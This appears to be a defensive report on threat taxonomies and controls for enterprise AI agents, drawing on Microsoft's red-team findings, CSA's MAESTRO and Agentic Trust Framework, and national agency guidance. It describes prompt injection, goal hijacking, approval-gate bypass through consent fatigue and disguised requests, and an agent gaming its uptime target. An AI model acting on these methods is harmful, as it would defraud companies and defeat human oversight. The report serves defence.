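| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, even though its code is clean | A currency-conversion plugin has a description that includes an instruction to favour one supplier |
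| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal, while it otherwise works normally | An agent looking for the cheapest office chairs starts looking for reasons to choose a particular seller |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or more authority than it has, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check | A travel-booking agent claims to act for the finance director, and the coordinating agent raises its spending limit |
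| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent | A banner on a stationery website leads a purchasing agent to add a printer to its order |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session skews later decisions, although no single step looks wrong | An agent reads a brochure that calls one caterer the company's usual choice, and an hour later it ignores the other quotes |
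| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these connections work, for example by using one server to override another | A newly connected calendar server changes how an agent uses the company's existing room-booking server |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as its tools or the rules that trigger an approval request | A customer-service agent reveals the refund amount above which it needs a manager's approval |

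These categories overlap. A tool description with a hidden instruction could count as supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse, depending on whether the analyst looks at where the tool came from or how it connects. Session context contamination resembles memory poisoning, but the contaminated material needn't outlast the session. Microsoft separates goal hijacking from agent compromise because an attacker can redirect an agent's goal without fully taking over the agent. A company that scored each of the seven new categories and added up the scores would therefore count some problems twice.

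Disclosing an agent's internal details can do more harm than disclosing a chatbot's instructions, which mostly damages the maker's reputation. The agent's details show an attacker which actions are possible and which ones a human will see. For example, a customer who knows that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval can ask for £95 several times.

The additions all concern security rather than safety. The first edition's safety failures included biased treatment of different users and the loss of staff knowledge, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't report how common such failures turned out to be. A red team that tests systems by attacking them isn't well placed to find problems that develop slowly in ordinary use.

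### What a year of red teaming found

Microsoft reports that its testers bypassed human approval "at very high frequency". Sometimes they relied on consent fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests multiply. In other cases, the agent didn't reliably trigger an approval request, or it took a series of steps that each seemed too minor to review but together did serious harm. In several engagements, the testers achieved outcomes such as data theft with no human action after the agent started. Better training for reviewers wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the attacks didn't depend on a reviewer's decision.

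Prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and the testers often combined them. Hostile instructions in outside content remained their most reliable way to get into a system, and a single successful injection could affect later sessions through the agent's memory. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no individual input or step looked unusual, and most of the systems lacked the whole-session analysis needed to spot them. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the agent disclosing details of its own design, often simply because the testers asked.

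The announcement gives all these frequencies in words, so "very high" could mean two-thirds of the engagements or nearly all of them. It doesn't state how many systems the team tested, how many attempts succeeded or how severe each result was. It also doesn't describe the approval gates that failed, so a company can't tell how closely they resemble its own. The findings are good evidence that skilled testers can get past approval gates in real products, but they don't include a failure rate that a company could use in a risk assessment.

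The red team's findings also don't show what criminals usually do. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises figures from Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* on attacks observed over 90 days on AI systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Malicious links passed through the outputs of models and tools made up 52% of the activity. Attempts to get around a model's safety rules made up 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Approval bypass isn't one of these four categories, though some cases might fall under abuse of tools and agents. The figures count attack activity, not successful attacks or losses, so they don't contradict the red team's findings. They suggest that a company shouldn't spend its whole security budget on approval gates.

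### Checking tools and agent identities

The first of the four groups of mitigations in version 2.0 covers the supply chain. Conventional software checks look for malicious code, but a sentence in a tool's description can also change an agent's behaviour. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat these descriptions as code.

The process starts with an inventory, called a software bill of materials, that lists every plugin, MCP server, prompt template and tool description the agent uses, as well as its ordinary code. Before installing a component, the company checks its digital signature and origin to confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions. It then pins the version, so the agent keeps using the checked copy until someone approves a new one. The company also monitors tool descriptions for changes.

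Suppose the accounts-payable agent uses an outside service to look up tax numbers. If the provider adds a line to the tool's description, pinning keeps the new text away from the agent until someone has read it. A signature alone wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest or hacked publisher can sign a harmful update. However, pinning also delays security fixes. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may also be able to change what the tool does without changing the description.

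The second group of mitigations concerns identity between agents. In one of version 1.0's scenarios, two agents are named "security_agent", and the impostor receives work meant for the real one. For high-risk settings, Microsoft recommends zero trust, which requires each agent to prove its identity instead of being trusted because of its name or its place in the workflow. Each agent receives a verifiable credential when it is created. Every message between agents then carries proof of the sender's identity, and the coordinating agent does not grant extra permissions merely because another agent claims a senior role.

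If the company split accounts payable between an agent that reads invoices and one that pays them, the paying agent could verify that a request came from the reading agent and not an impostor. It still couldn't tell whether a forged invoice had misled the reading agent, because that agent's credentials would be genuine either way. The damage a hijacked agent can do therefore still depends on the permissions attached to its identity.

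Microsoft warns that both groups are difficult to add to a running system and cost much less if developers include them from the start. A company that buys its agent will depend on the vendor for most of these mitigations, but it can still ask for the inventory and find out whether the vendor can change a tool description without notice.

### Hardened approval

Microsoft bases its third group of recommendations on its main finding. It advises companies to audit the approval process as a security control, including the wording and timing of each request.

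The first step is to split compound actions before a human sees them. Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks to "complete the month-end supplier run", which consists of 50 payments and one change of bank details. A clerk who checks the total and approves the run also approves the change, perhaps without noticing it. If the harness splits the run into its parts, the change appears as a separate request. But splitting everything would turn one request into 51 and worsen consent fatigue, so the company also needs a way to decide which parts a person should review individually.

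The system should then write each request from the tool call, not from the agent's description of it. A hijacked agent might describe its action as "updating a supplier's contact record" when the tool call contains a new account number. Microsoft uses the term "description laundering" for getting a harmful action approved by describing it as harmless. The harness can prevent this by taking the tool's name and values from the call and displaying the supplier, the old account number and the new one. Accurate wording also helps when there is no attack. In a scenario from version 1.0, a user approves an email without seeing the recipients or the contents, and the agent sends a sensitive document to people who shouldn't have it.

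A fixed template can present a simple tool call, but a long script or a complicated database command needs a summary that a clerk can understand. If another AI model writes the summary, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. For such actions, it may be safer to restrict what the agent can run than to rely on a clerk's reading of a summary.

The gate also has to trigger deterministically, so that the same kind of action always produces an approval request. Many agents decide for themselves when to ask. Suppose an agent asks for approval on 99% of bank-detail changes. With 20 changes a month, it would miss one about every five months even without an attacker. An attacker would cause more misses by steering the agent towards the cases in which it doesn't ask. Mondaq quotes the *Digital Defense Report* as calling overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the decision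 to request it is "often made by the same system an attacker can manipulate". A deterministic gate is a structural control rather than a prompt-layer one, because the harness or the payment system holds every change to a bank-details field, whatever the model decides.

Microsoft recommends stricter approval as actions become harder to reverse and as their blast radius (the damage one action or component can do if it goes wrong) grows. The agent could make a ledger entry without asking, because a wrong entry is easy to correct and affects only one record. A £200 payment may be hard to recover, but the loss is limited to £200. The loss from a change of bank details has no fixed limit, so the change justifies a separate request and a phone call, or even a second approver. Grading actions this way offsets the extra requests that splitting creates, because the clerk reviews only the important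 ones. Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify tiers or thresholds, so each company has to set them.

Finally, the system should monitor the approval requests. If an agent that normally proposes 20 bank-detail changes a month proposes 60 in an afternoon, someone may be trying to wear the reviewer down. The harness could hold the batch until a supervisor has looked at it. Version 1.0 had already compared this problem to attacks on login systems in which an attacker repeatedly triggers sign-in prompts until the user accepts one.

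None of these measures makes the reviewer do the checking. Microsoft's announcement gives no results from systems with hardened approval, so it is unclear how much the measures reduce successful attacks. Answering that would also require independent evidence about how reviewers behave.

### Protecting the session

The fourth group of mitigations protects the session's context, meaning everything the model is given as it works, including instructions, documents and earlier results. Suppose that early in a long session, the agent reads a supplier's email claiming that the finance department has already checked all the supplier's invoices. If the agent accepts this as fact, it may skip a check before a payment twenty steps later, when the email is no longer the obvious cause.

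Microsoft recommends recording where each part of the context came from and keeping trusted instructions separate from outside content. The system can then recognise that the claim about the finance department came from the supplier. Microsoft also recommends monitoring how the context builds up and limiting how much outside material can influence one session. The accounts-payable company could start a new session for each of its 1,000 monthly invoices, so that text in one invoice couldn't carry over to the next unless the agent saved it to memory.

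The labels are less dependable than the fresh sessions. Bryan and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the fact that agents can't tell instructions from data, and a label in the context helps only if the model follows it. The harness could instead accept proof of a finance check only from the company's own records, regardless of what is in the supplier's email.

### Limits of the taxonomy

Microsoft warns that version 2.0 is a threat-modelling tool, not a compliance checklist, so a company should first drop the categories that can't occur in its system. If the accounts-payable agent works alone and connects to the ledger directly, inter-agent trust escalation and visual attacks on computer-use agents don't apply. Session context contamination does apply, because the agent reads emails from outsiders. A company could tick off every category and still have no check on changed account numbers.

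Some of Microsoft's advice is hard to reconcile with that warning. Microsoft tells red teams to make all seven additions mandatory, and it singles out visual attacks among the tests that any agent handling live business data should undergo. Testing for visual attacks makes little sense if the agent takes no input from a screen. The instruction to ask whether a failure can occur in the particular system is the better guide.

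Microsoft also has a commercial interest here, since it builds agents and sells products for controlling them. On 19 October 2026 it announced features that assess each agent's risk and adjust its permissions, and "Guardian Agents" that supervise other agents, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. These products overlap with the taxonomy's advice on identity and monitoring. The overlap doesn't make the advice wrong, and a company can follow most of it without buying anything from Microsoft. But customers can't check the red-team findings against published counts, so they have to rely on Microsoft's own account of how serious the problem is.

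Agreement with OWASP's list of risks for agents isn't fully independent support either. According to Microsoft, Bryan and another contributor to the taxonomy, Daniel Jones, served on the expert board that reviewed that list.

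## The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO threat model and Agentic Trust Framework

MAESTRO is a method for working out which failures can happen in a company's own system, a task Microsoft's taxonomy leaves to the company. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, published it in February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. A year later, the Alliance published a separate Agentic Trust Framework on how much freedom to give an agent, which a threat model doesn't settle. Both now belong to a larger set of papers, some of which were still drafts in autumn 2026.

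### What older methods missed

Security engineers modelled threats long before AI agents existed. Their best-known method, STRIDE, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst marks a system's trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust, and looks for the six threats at each one.

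Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but finds gaps in it and in five other methods. They don't deal well with an agent that chooses its own actions, or whose goal drifts from the one its owner intended. They give little guidance on attacks against the model itself, such as poisoning its training data or copying it through repeated queries. They also neglect interactions between agents, such as several trading agents jointly manipulating a price. Other gaps concern agents' dependence on outside models and libraries of uncertain origin, and the difficulty of finding out why an agent failed. PASTA ranks threats by their effect on the business, but its seven stages take a lot of work. LINDDUN mostly covers privacy.

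*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) explains why trust boundaries are a particular problem for AI agents. A conventional accounts program moves data from the inbox to the ledger by the same route every time, so an analyst can inspect that route. An agent's model decides as it works whether to open a file, query a database or send a message. Each choice crosses a different boundary, and the text of an invoice can influence which one the model makes.

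Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* also notes that STRIDE dates from 1999 and assumes that software behaves the same way each time, but language models don't, and prompt injection exploits the flexibility that makes them useful. The magazine therefore argues that companies can expect only statistical assurances that an AI system is secure.

### The seven layers

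Version 1 of MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each, including 13 for the top layer. Huang advises companies to choose controls that suit each layer's threats, but doesn't list controls layer by layer. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, April 2025) does so for A2A, a standard that lets independent agents exchange tasks. The threats and controls in the table come from that paper.

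| Layer | What it covers | One threat | One control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model | A crafted message makes the model produce harmful output | Check the output before passing it on |
| 2. Data operations | Data the agent reads, stores and retrieves | Malicious content in a file distorts a decision | Record where each piece of data came from |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building and connecting agents | An attacker impersonates a trusted agent | Make both sides of a connection prove their identity |
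| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and containers | A flood of requests makes agents unavailable | Limit the rate of requests |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | An attacker edits the logs to hide an intrusion | Sign log entries so that changes show |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls, credentials and privacy rules | An attacker steals an agent's credentials | Keep keys in secure hardware and replace them regularly |
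| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents' dealings with each other and with users | A compromised agent attacks other agents | Isolate agents from one another in sandboxes |

Most of these are ordinary security controls. The layers are useful mainly as a reminder to check places that analysts easily forget, such as the logs.

The boundaries between layers are less clear than they appear in the table. Layer 6 applies to all the others, and every threat that Huang originally listed there concerns AI agents used as security tools, such as intrusion detectors. A company without such tools could skip the list, whereas Huang and Habler use the layer for credentials and personal data. Impersonation of an agent is in layer 7 of Huang's original list but layer 3 of the later analysis. The choice of layer matters little if the analyst finds the threat, but inconsistent choices make two companies' threat models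 hard to compare layer by layer.

### Threats that cross layers

Huang also wants analysts to look for attacks that start in one layer and do damage in another. In his example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent (layer 4) and puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next model update uses that data for training, which corrupts the model (layer 1). A company that rents its model from a vendor may not face this exact chain. In accounts payable, a more likely chain starts with hidden text in an invoice (layer 2), which changes the model's output (layer 1) and causes the harness (layer 3) to send a request for new bank details.

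The analysis has six steps, applied here to accounts payable:

1. Break the system into the seven layers and write down what the agent can do, what its goal is and what it interacts with. The list would include the email inbox, the ledger and the payment system.
2. Go through the threats for each layer and adapt them to the system. Data tampering might become "an invoice contains false account details".
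3. Look for attacks that cross layers, such as the hidden text that leads to a change of bank details.
4. Assess each threat's likelihood and impact, and rank the threats.
5. Choose controls for the highest-ranked threats.
6. Put the controls in place, watch for new threats and update the analysis when the system changes.

For the fifth step, Huang suggests general measures such as several layers of defence, an incident plan and monitoring across the whole system. He also suggests measures specific to AI, including training the model on hostile examples and using formal methods to verify the agent's behaviour. A company that buys its agent usually can't do either of the last two, but it can monitor the agent as it works and attack its own system to find weaknesses.

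These measures don't include an approval gate or a way to shut an agent down. For systems that involve people in the agent's work, Huang describes the threat of an attacker manipulating human feedback to change how the agent behaves, but he doesn't mention reviewers who approve requests without reading them.

### One threat from layer to mitigation

Huang and Habler's analysis of Agent-to-Agent (A2A) shows how the method works on a single threat. Suppose a supplier's billing agent sends invoices to the accounts-payable agent through A2A. Each agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a public file that gives its abilities, its web address and how others should authenticate to it. Before exchanging tasks, one agent reads the other's card.

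Huang and Habler first match the parts of A2A to MAESTRO's layers and place the agent card in layer 3. They then consider how someone could abuse the card and record unauthorised impersonation as threat T3.1. Cards are easy to fake and authentication may be poor, so an attacker could publish a false card in the supplier's name or steal the real agent's credentials. They rate the likelihood as medium, and the impact and overall risk as high.

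They recommend three mitigations. The first is a decentralised identifier. An agent can use a cryptographic key to prove that it controls this identifier. The second is strong authentication, such as mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, along with timestamped signatures that stop an attacker from reusing an old message. The third is a registry where an agent can check whether another agent is legitimate. An impostor with a copy of the supplier's card would then fail to connect, because it wouldn't have the matching private key.

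These checks don't work if the attacker has stolen the key. The analysis covers key theft in layer 6, where the controls are secure storage and regular replacement of keys. Its examples of cross-layer attacks include using stolen credentials to send malicious messages. An analyst who looked only at layer 3 might not have considered threats beyond those the certificates address. Huang and Habler leave testing the controls for later, so the example shows how to reason about a threat but not how well the defences work.

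### Ranking the risks

The same analysis shows a weakness in how MAESTRO ranks risks. Huang and Habler rate nine of their 14 threats as high, which doesn't help a company decide what to fix first. They rate impersonation as high because its likelihood is medium and its impact is high, but they rate log tampering as "Medium-High" even though its likelihood is also medium and its impact potentially high. They don't rate the threat of agents exceeding their delegated authority. Huang's original instructions refer to a risk matrix for rating risks but don't provide one.

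Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) later designed AAGATE, a system for controlling agents in production, and used MAESTRO only to map the threats. To measure them, they combined OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, with SSVC, a method of deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first. A company can likewise use MAESTRO to find threats and its existing risk method to rank them. For the accounts-payable agent, the amount of money at stake would be a more useful measure than a verbal label.

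### The effort it takes

A bigger practical problem is that people don't carry out the analysis. Leath and Huang report that most of the teams Leath worked with had read the MAESTRO paper, agreed with it and gone back to their usual code scanners. Written threat models also go out of date whenever a developer gives an agent a new tool or edits its prompt.

Leath and Huang's answer is TITO, an open-source program that searches an agent's code for threats and sorts them by MAESTRO layer. They ran it on an assistant that could run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO identified 169 data flows and nine threats. One was a prompt injection that could reach every tool, because nothing checked the model's requests before the tools carried them out. The assistant also saved its conversations, so one successful injection could affect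 later sessions. An ordinary scanner might have flagged the command tool without showing that a stranger's message could control it.

TITO can also scan every proposed code change, show developers only the threats it adds, and block the change if those threats are serious. This keeps threat models more current than an annual review would. But TITO covers only layers 1 to 3, and Leath and Huang acknowledge that the other layers require information from running systems. They don't report how many of its findings were false alarms or how it compares with a human analyst, and they have an interest in promoting it. TITO also recommended 204 fixes for one moderately complex agent, which shifts much of the effort from finding problems to choosing among fixes. Leath and Huang reply that TITO ranks the fixes, and that securing stored data and secrets addressed nearly half the threats in their example.

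Others have tried to make MAESTRO easier to follow. Agentic Threat Modeling (2026), an independent playbook based on MAESTRO and OWASP's guidance, has ten phases and 13 modules. It also offers newcomers a 30-minute minimum version, which may be enough to find the path from an invoice to a bank account, but probably not to examine every layer.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, argues that a full MAESTRO analysis is often unnecessary. In its example, an agent that only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles needs no more than STRIDE, because replacing it with ordinary software would barely change the threats. MAESTRO becomes useful once the agent can book flights through outside companies. By that standard, the accounts-payable agent would also benefit from MAESTRO, because it reads outsiders' emails and moves money.

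Bishop Fox also recommends adding the people and systems that might cause harm, whether or not they intend it. For example, an employee might write a date in the wrong format, or an airline might move costs from the fare into fees so that the agent mistakes its flight for the cheapest. The firm warns against getting "bogged down in conceptual models" and judges a threat model by whether it improves security. Its own examples support this advice, since they place an agent's excessive permissions in layer 6 in one passage and layer 4 in another, though the fix is the same.

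Another complaint is that MAESTRO is one framework too many. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely*, a newsletter by a friend of Huang's, raises this objection and responds that older methods have gaps. Those gaps are real, but the newsletter doesn't show that MAESTRO closes them. Neither Bishop Fox nor Leath and Huang report a test comparing what analysts found when they used STRIDE and MAESTRO on the same agent.

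### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The domains follow the Alliance's reference architecture, a standard description of the parts of an agent system, which it released the same day. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) divides that architecture as follows:

- layers 1 to 3: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge
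- layers 4 to 7: agency, environment and execution
- layers 8 to 10: governance and accountability

Companies with a version 1 analysis may have to re-sort their findings, because the reference architecture adds three layers and also changes what the existing layer numbers cover. For example, layer 4 in version 1 is deployment and infrastructure. In the reference architecture, infrastructure belongs to layers 1 to 3, and layer 4 is in the domain that covers the agent's actions.

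Version 2 also adds a central "Trust Control Plane". In computing, a control plane is the part of a system that decides what the other parts may do. The Alliance wants layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management to extend across the whole system and enforce this central control. In accounts payable, a company could build this by having the ledger, the payment system and the supplier database check the agent's permissions with a single service. The company could then cut off the agent from all three systems at once. But the service would become an attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it could grant permissions in all of them.

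On 21 September, three months after version 2's release, the Alliance's page still labelled it as open for peer review, and no final edition appears to have replaced it. By 24 November the page for the reference architecture had no such label, but it listed the paper as unavailable. The abstract of version 2 describes the new structure without listing each layer's threats or the controls a company must have, so it isn't enough for an analysis. Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, still used the seven layers in August and described MAESTRO as officially adopted by the Alliance. For now, version 1 is the safer basis for an analysis.

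### The five elements of the Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) presents MAESTRO as a way to find what could go wrong and the new framework as a way to keep agents under control. The framework applies zero trust to agents through five elements, each with five core requirements. The table shows a selection, using accounts payable as an example.

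| Element | Some of the requirements | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique identifier, a named owner and a documented purpose | The agent has its own login, and the finance manager owns it |
| Behaviour | Logs of every action and a baseline of normal activity | An alert goes out if 60 bank-detail changes arrive in an afternoon |
| Data governance | Checks on inputs and outputs, and a record of where data came from | The harness rejects an invoice with a malformed account number |
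| Segmentation | Lists of permitted resources and actions, with limits on each transaction and on total damage | The agent can pay only suppliers on file, up to a daily total |
| Incident response | An automatic halt after repeated failures, a manual kill switch and a way to undo actions | A supervisor can stop the agent and cancel unsent payments |

Most of the segmentation requirements are structural controls. The limit on total damage is useful even with a cap on individual payments, because a thief who can't take £50,000 in one payment might take it in a hundred payments of £500.

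The kill switch has to work in under one second. That limit is unusually specific, but it covers only the time after someone decides to use the switch. If a clerk takes two days to notice a diverted payment, a fast switch won't recover the money. The Alliance's suggested timetable also undermines the requirement, because it puts a first version into production in two to three weeks, with an automatic halt after failures, while the recommended build order leaves the kill switch until week five. A company can easily fix this by building the switch before the agent goes live.

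### Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal

The framework's most distinctive feature is its four levels of autonomy, which an agent passes through in order. The Alliance named them after jobs so that managers would think of agents as "digital employees".

| Level | What the agent may do | Human involvement | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data, analyse it, write reports and flag problems | Continuous oversight | Flags invoices that don't match an order |
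| Junior | Also draft content and recommend actions, and carry them out after approval | A person approves every action | Prepares payments for a clerk to approve |
| Senior | Also carry out approved types of action within set limits | People receive a notification after each action | Pays invoices below a limit and notifies the clerk |
| Principal | Also run an approved area of work and request temporary extra access | People set strategy and handle unusual cases | Runs the whole process and refers odd invoices to a clerk |

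An Intern agent can't change a record or send a message, so hidden text in an invoice could distort its report but couldn't trigger a payment. The agent can still leak information, so the company should control who receives its reports.

The move from Junior to Senior is abrupt. As a Junior, the accounts-payable agent would need 2,020 approvals a month, and as a Senior it would need none for the types of action the company had approved. Singapore's scheme has a level in between, where people approve only critical steps. A company can create a similar level by leaving bank-detail changes off the Senior agent's list of approved actions. Being notified of these changes is a weak substitute for approving them, because the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the notification.

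### Promotion and demotion

To move up a level, an agent has to pass five gates: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. The requirements become stricter at each level.

| Evidence | For promotion to Junior | For promotion to Senior | For promotion to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the previous level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy of recommendations or actions | No threshold | Above 95% | Above 99% |
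| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security checks | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholders' agreement | Also a calculation of the return on investment | Same as for Senior |
| Incidents | No critical incidents | Also causes found and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
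| Approval | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

An agent could therefore reach Principal in 14 weeks. Requiring several kinds of evidence is sensible, since an accurate agent may still be easy to attack. But the Alliance doesn't explain why it chose these periods and percentages or report results from agents that met them.

A more basic problem with the accuracy threshold is that, elsewhere in the same document, the Cloud Security Alliance defines the 95% test for Junior agents as the share of recommendations that people accept. It also names approval fatigue as a main risk at that level. A tired reviewer who accepts everything would give the agent a perfect score. IMDA, by contrast, treats a very low rejection rate as a possible sign of automation bias.

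An overall percentage can also hide failures in the rare actions that matter most. Suppose a careful clerk rejects all 20 changes to bank details that the accounts-payable agent proposes in a month and accepts its other 2,000 actions. The acceptance rate is just over 99%, which is enough for promotion to Senior, even though the agent got all 20 changes wrong. To prevent this, the company would have to measure each type of action separately and check a sample of approved actions against original records.

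Another weakness is that the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, even though a Senior agent already acts without prior approval. The accounts-payable agent could therefore be making payments before anyone had to test it with hostile invoices. A penetration test might include such invoices, but the company would need to specify them.

The only firm rule for demotion in the Alliance's article is that any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. The article also requires every system to have a way to fall back to less autonomy when problems occur. Agentic Trust's *Perspective*, a secondary account of the framework, gives more detailed rules. A critical incident sends an agent at any level back to Intern, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period cause it to drop one level. Changing the underlying model restarts the evaluation,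 which makes sense because the old record describes a different model. But if the vendor changed the model every three months, the agent would never complete the 14 weeks needed to reach Principal.

The Alliance gives one example to support gradual promotion. After an automated workflow with too much access nearly caused an incident, a healthcare IT team introduced an agent as an Intern and had staff review all its output for two weeks. They then made it a Junior for four weeks, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The Alliance reports less risk and faster work but gives no figures for either. The account ends before the agent acts without approval, so it provides no evidence about the Senior and Principal levels.

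### Joining the framework to the control plane

In March 2026 the Alliance's chief executive introduced a wider programme in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026). The next month the Alliance announced that it had acquired two specifications for agents, including one called Autonomous Action Runtime Management, according to *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (Virtualization Review, 2026). The programme's Agentic Control Plane is a governance framework that the people responsible for agents use to direct them. It is separate from the similarly named Trust Control Plane in MAESTRO version 2.

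According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the reference architecture describes the parts of an agent system, and the Agentic Control Plane sets the direction for governing them. The Agentic Trust Framework supplies the working rules, such as the five elements and four levels, and MAESTRO identifies the risks those rules have to address. In accounts payable, for example, a MAESTRO analysis might find that an invoice can trigger a change of bank details. The company could then keep the agent at the Junior level for that action.

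A company can use MAESTRO without adopting the Agentic Trust Framework or the reference architecture. Version 1 of MAESTRO prescribes an analysis and some general mitigations. The autonomy levels, the tests for promotion between them, and the one-second kill switch come from the Agentic Trust Framework. The reference architecture adds a matrix of controls, a cycle for managing agents from identification to assurance, and a six-level model of security maturity, which is separate from the four levels of agent autonomy.

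The paper that connects the Agentic Trust Framework to the control plane was also open for peer review on 21 September. The framework's main specification is in a public repository owned by MassiveScale.AI, a company that offers training, certification and help implementing the framework. A company that adopts the four levels should therefore keep a dated copy of the criteria it used, so that an auditor can later check a promotion against them.

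## Guidance from national cyber security agencies on adopting agents

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is more restrictive than the Agentic Trust Framework, which lets a company promote an agent until it runs a whole area of work. In September 2026, the Australian agency followed the paper with guidance on the harness, the software around the model, where a company can enforce such restrictions.

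### The issuing agencies and their editions

The other five authors are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May, while Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, dates the NSA's announcement to 30 April. Australia appears to have led the work, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes Canada as joining the Australian agency.

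Canada also issued its own edition on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", where the Australian text has "with security in mind". Both editions advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks and warn against giving them broad access. The Canadian contents list has no entry for two parts of the Australian edition, a chapter on future risks and an appendix of basic security measures to put in place before using agents. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page lists the chapter on future risks. Companies that want the appendix can find it in the Australian edition.

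### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies consider agents suitable for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks. Even for these, they ask organisations to consider other solutions, including dropping work of little value. For example, a supplier that sends 40 small invoices a month could send one combined invoice, which would reduce the number of payments without any AI.

The agencies don't list uses to avoid or define "low-risk". Their closest advice to a ban is never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They wrote the guidance partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where they acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work, so the limit seems to apply to the task rather than the sector. A power company could presumably let an agent summarise maintenance reports but not operate the grid.

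Accounts payable is repetitive and mostly well defined, but it involves moving money and handling bank details. Taken literally, the guidance means the company shouldn't let an agent make payments at all. It could let the agent match invoices to purchase orders and flag discrepancies, and leave the payments to a clerk.

The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice on approving high-impact actions, because an agent confined to low-risk tasks would rarely need to take such actions. One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a riskier one, and the agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into higher-risk activities by itself. Still, a company could cite the advice on approval to justify letting its agent make payments, and its auditor could object that the guidance opens by limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

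The UK NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares prompt injection with an older kind of attack on databases. It says that a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after the company has added its defences may be a poor use for a language model. For accounts payable, the company would need to ask how much money it could lose if a hidden instruction got through.

### Five categories of risk

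The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give a hypothetical scenario for each.

| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets up permissions, outside components or boundaries badly | A compromised scheduling component gives an attacker access to customers' accounts |
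| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing one another unclear tasks, overload the system and accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component or decision caused an error | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their fragmented logs don't show why |

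Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause restarts, which would meet its target but leave the system exposed. Researchers call this specification gaming. Least privilege helps because an agent without permission to change update settings can't disable the updates.

The categories overlap, as Microsoft's do. The procurement scenario, for example, involves a weak identity check and a compromised tool as well as excessive privileges. A separate category for accountability is still useful, because a company that carefully limits each agent's access may be unable to explain a wrong payment.

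### The support-desk example

The design and configuration scenario combines several ordinary lapses. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve customers' account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. The system then keeps using that first authorisation decision instead of checking again.

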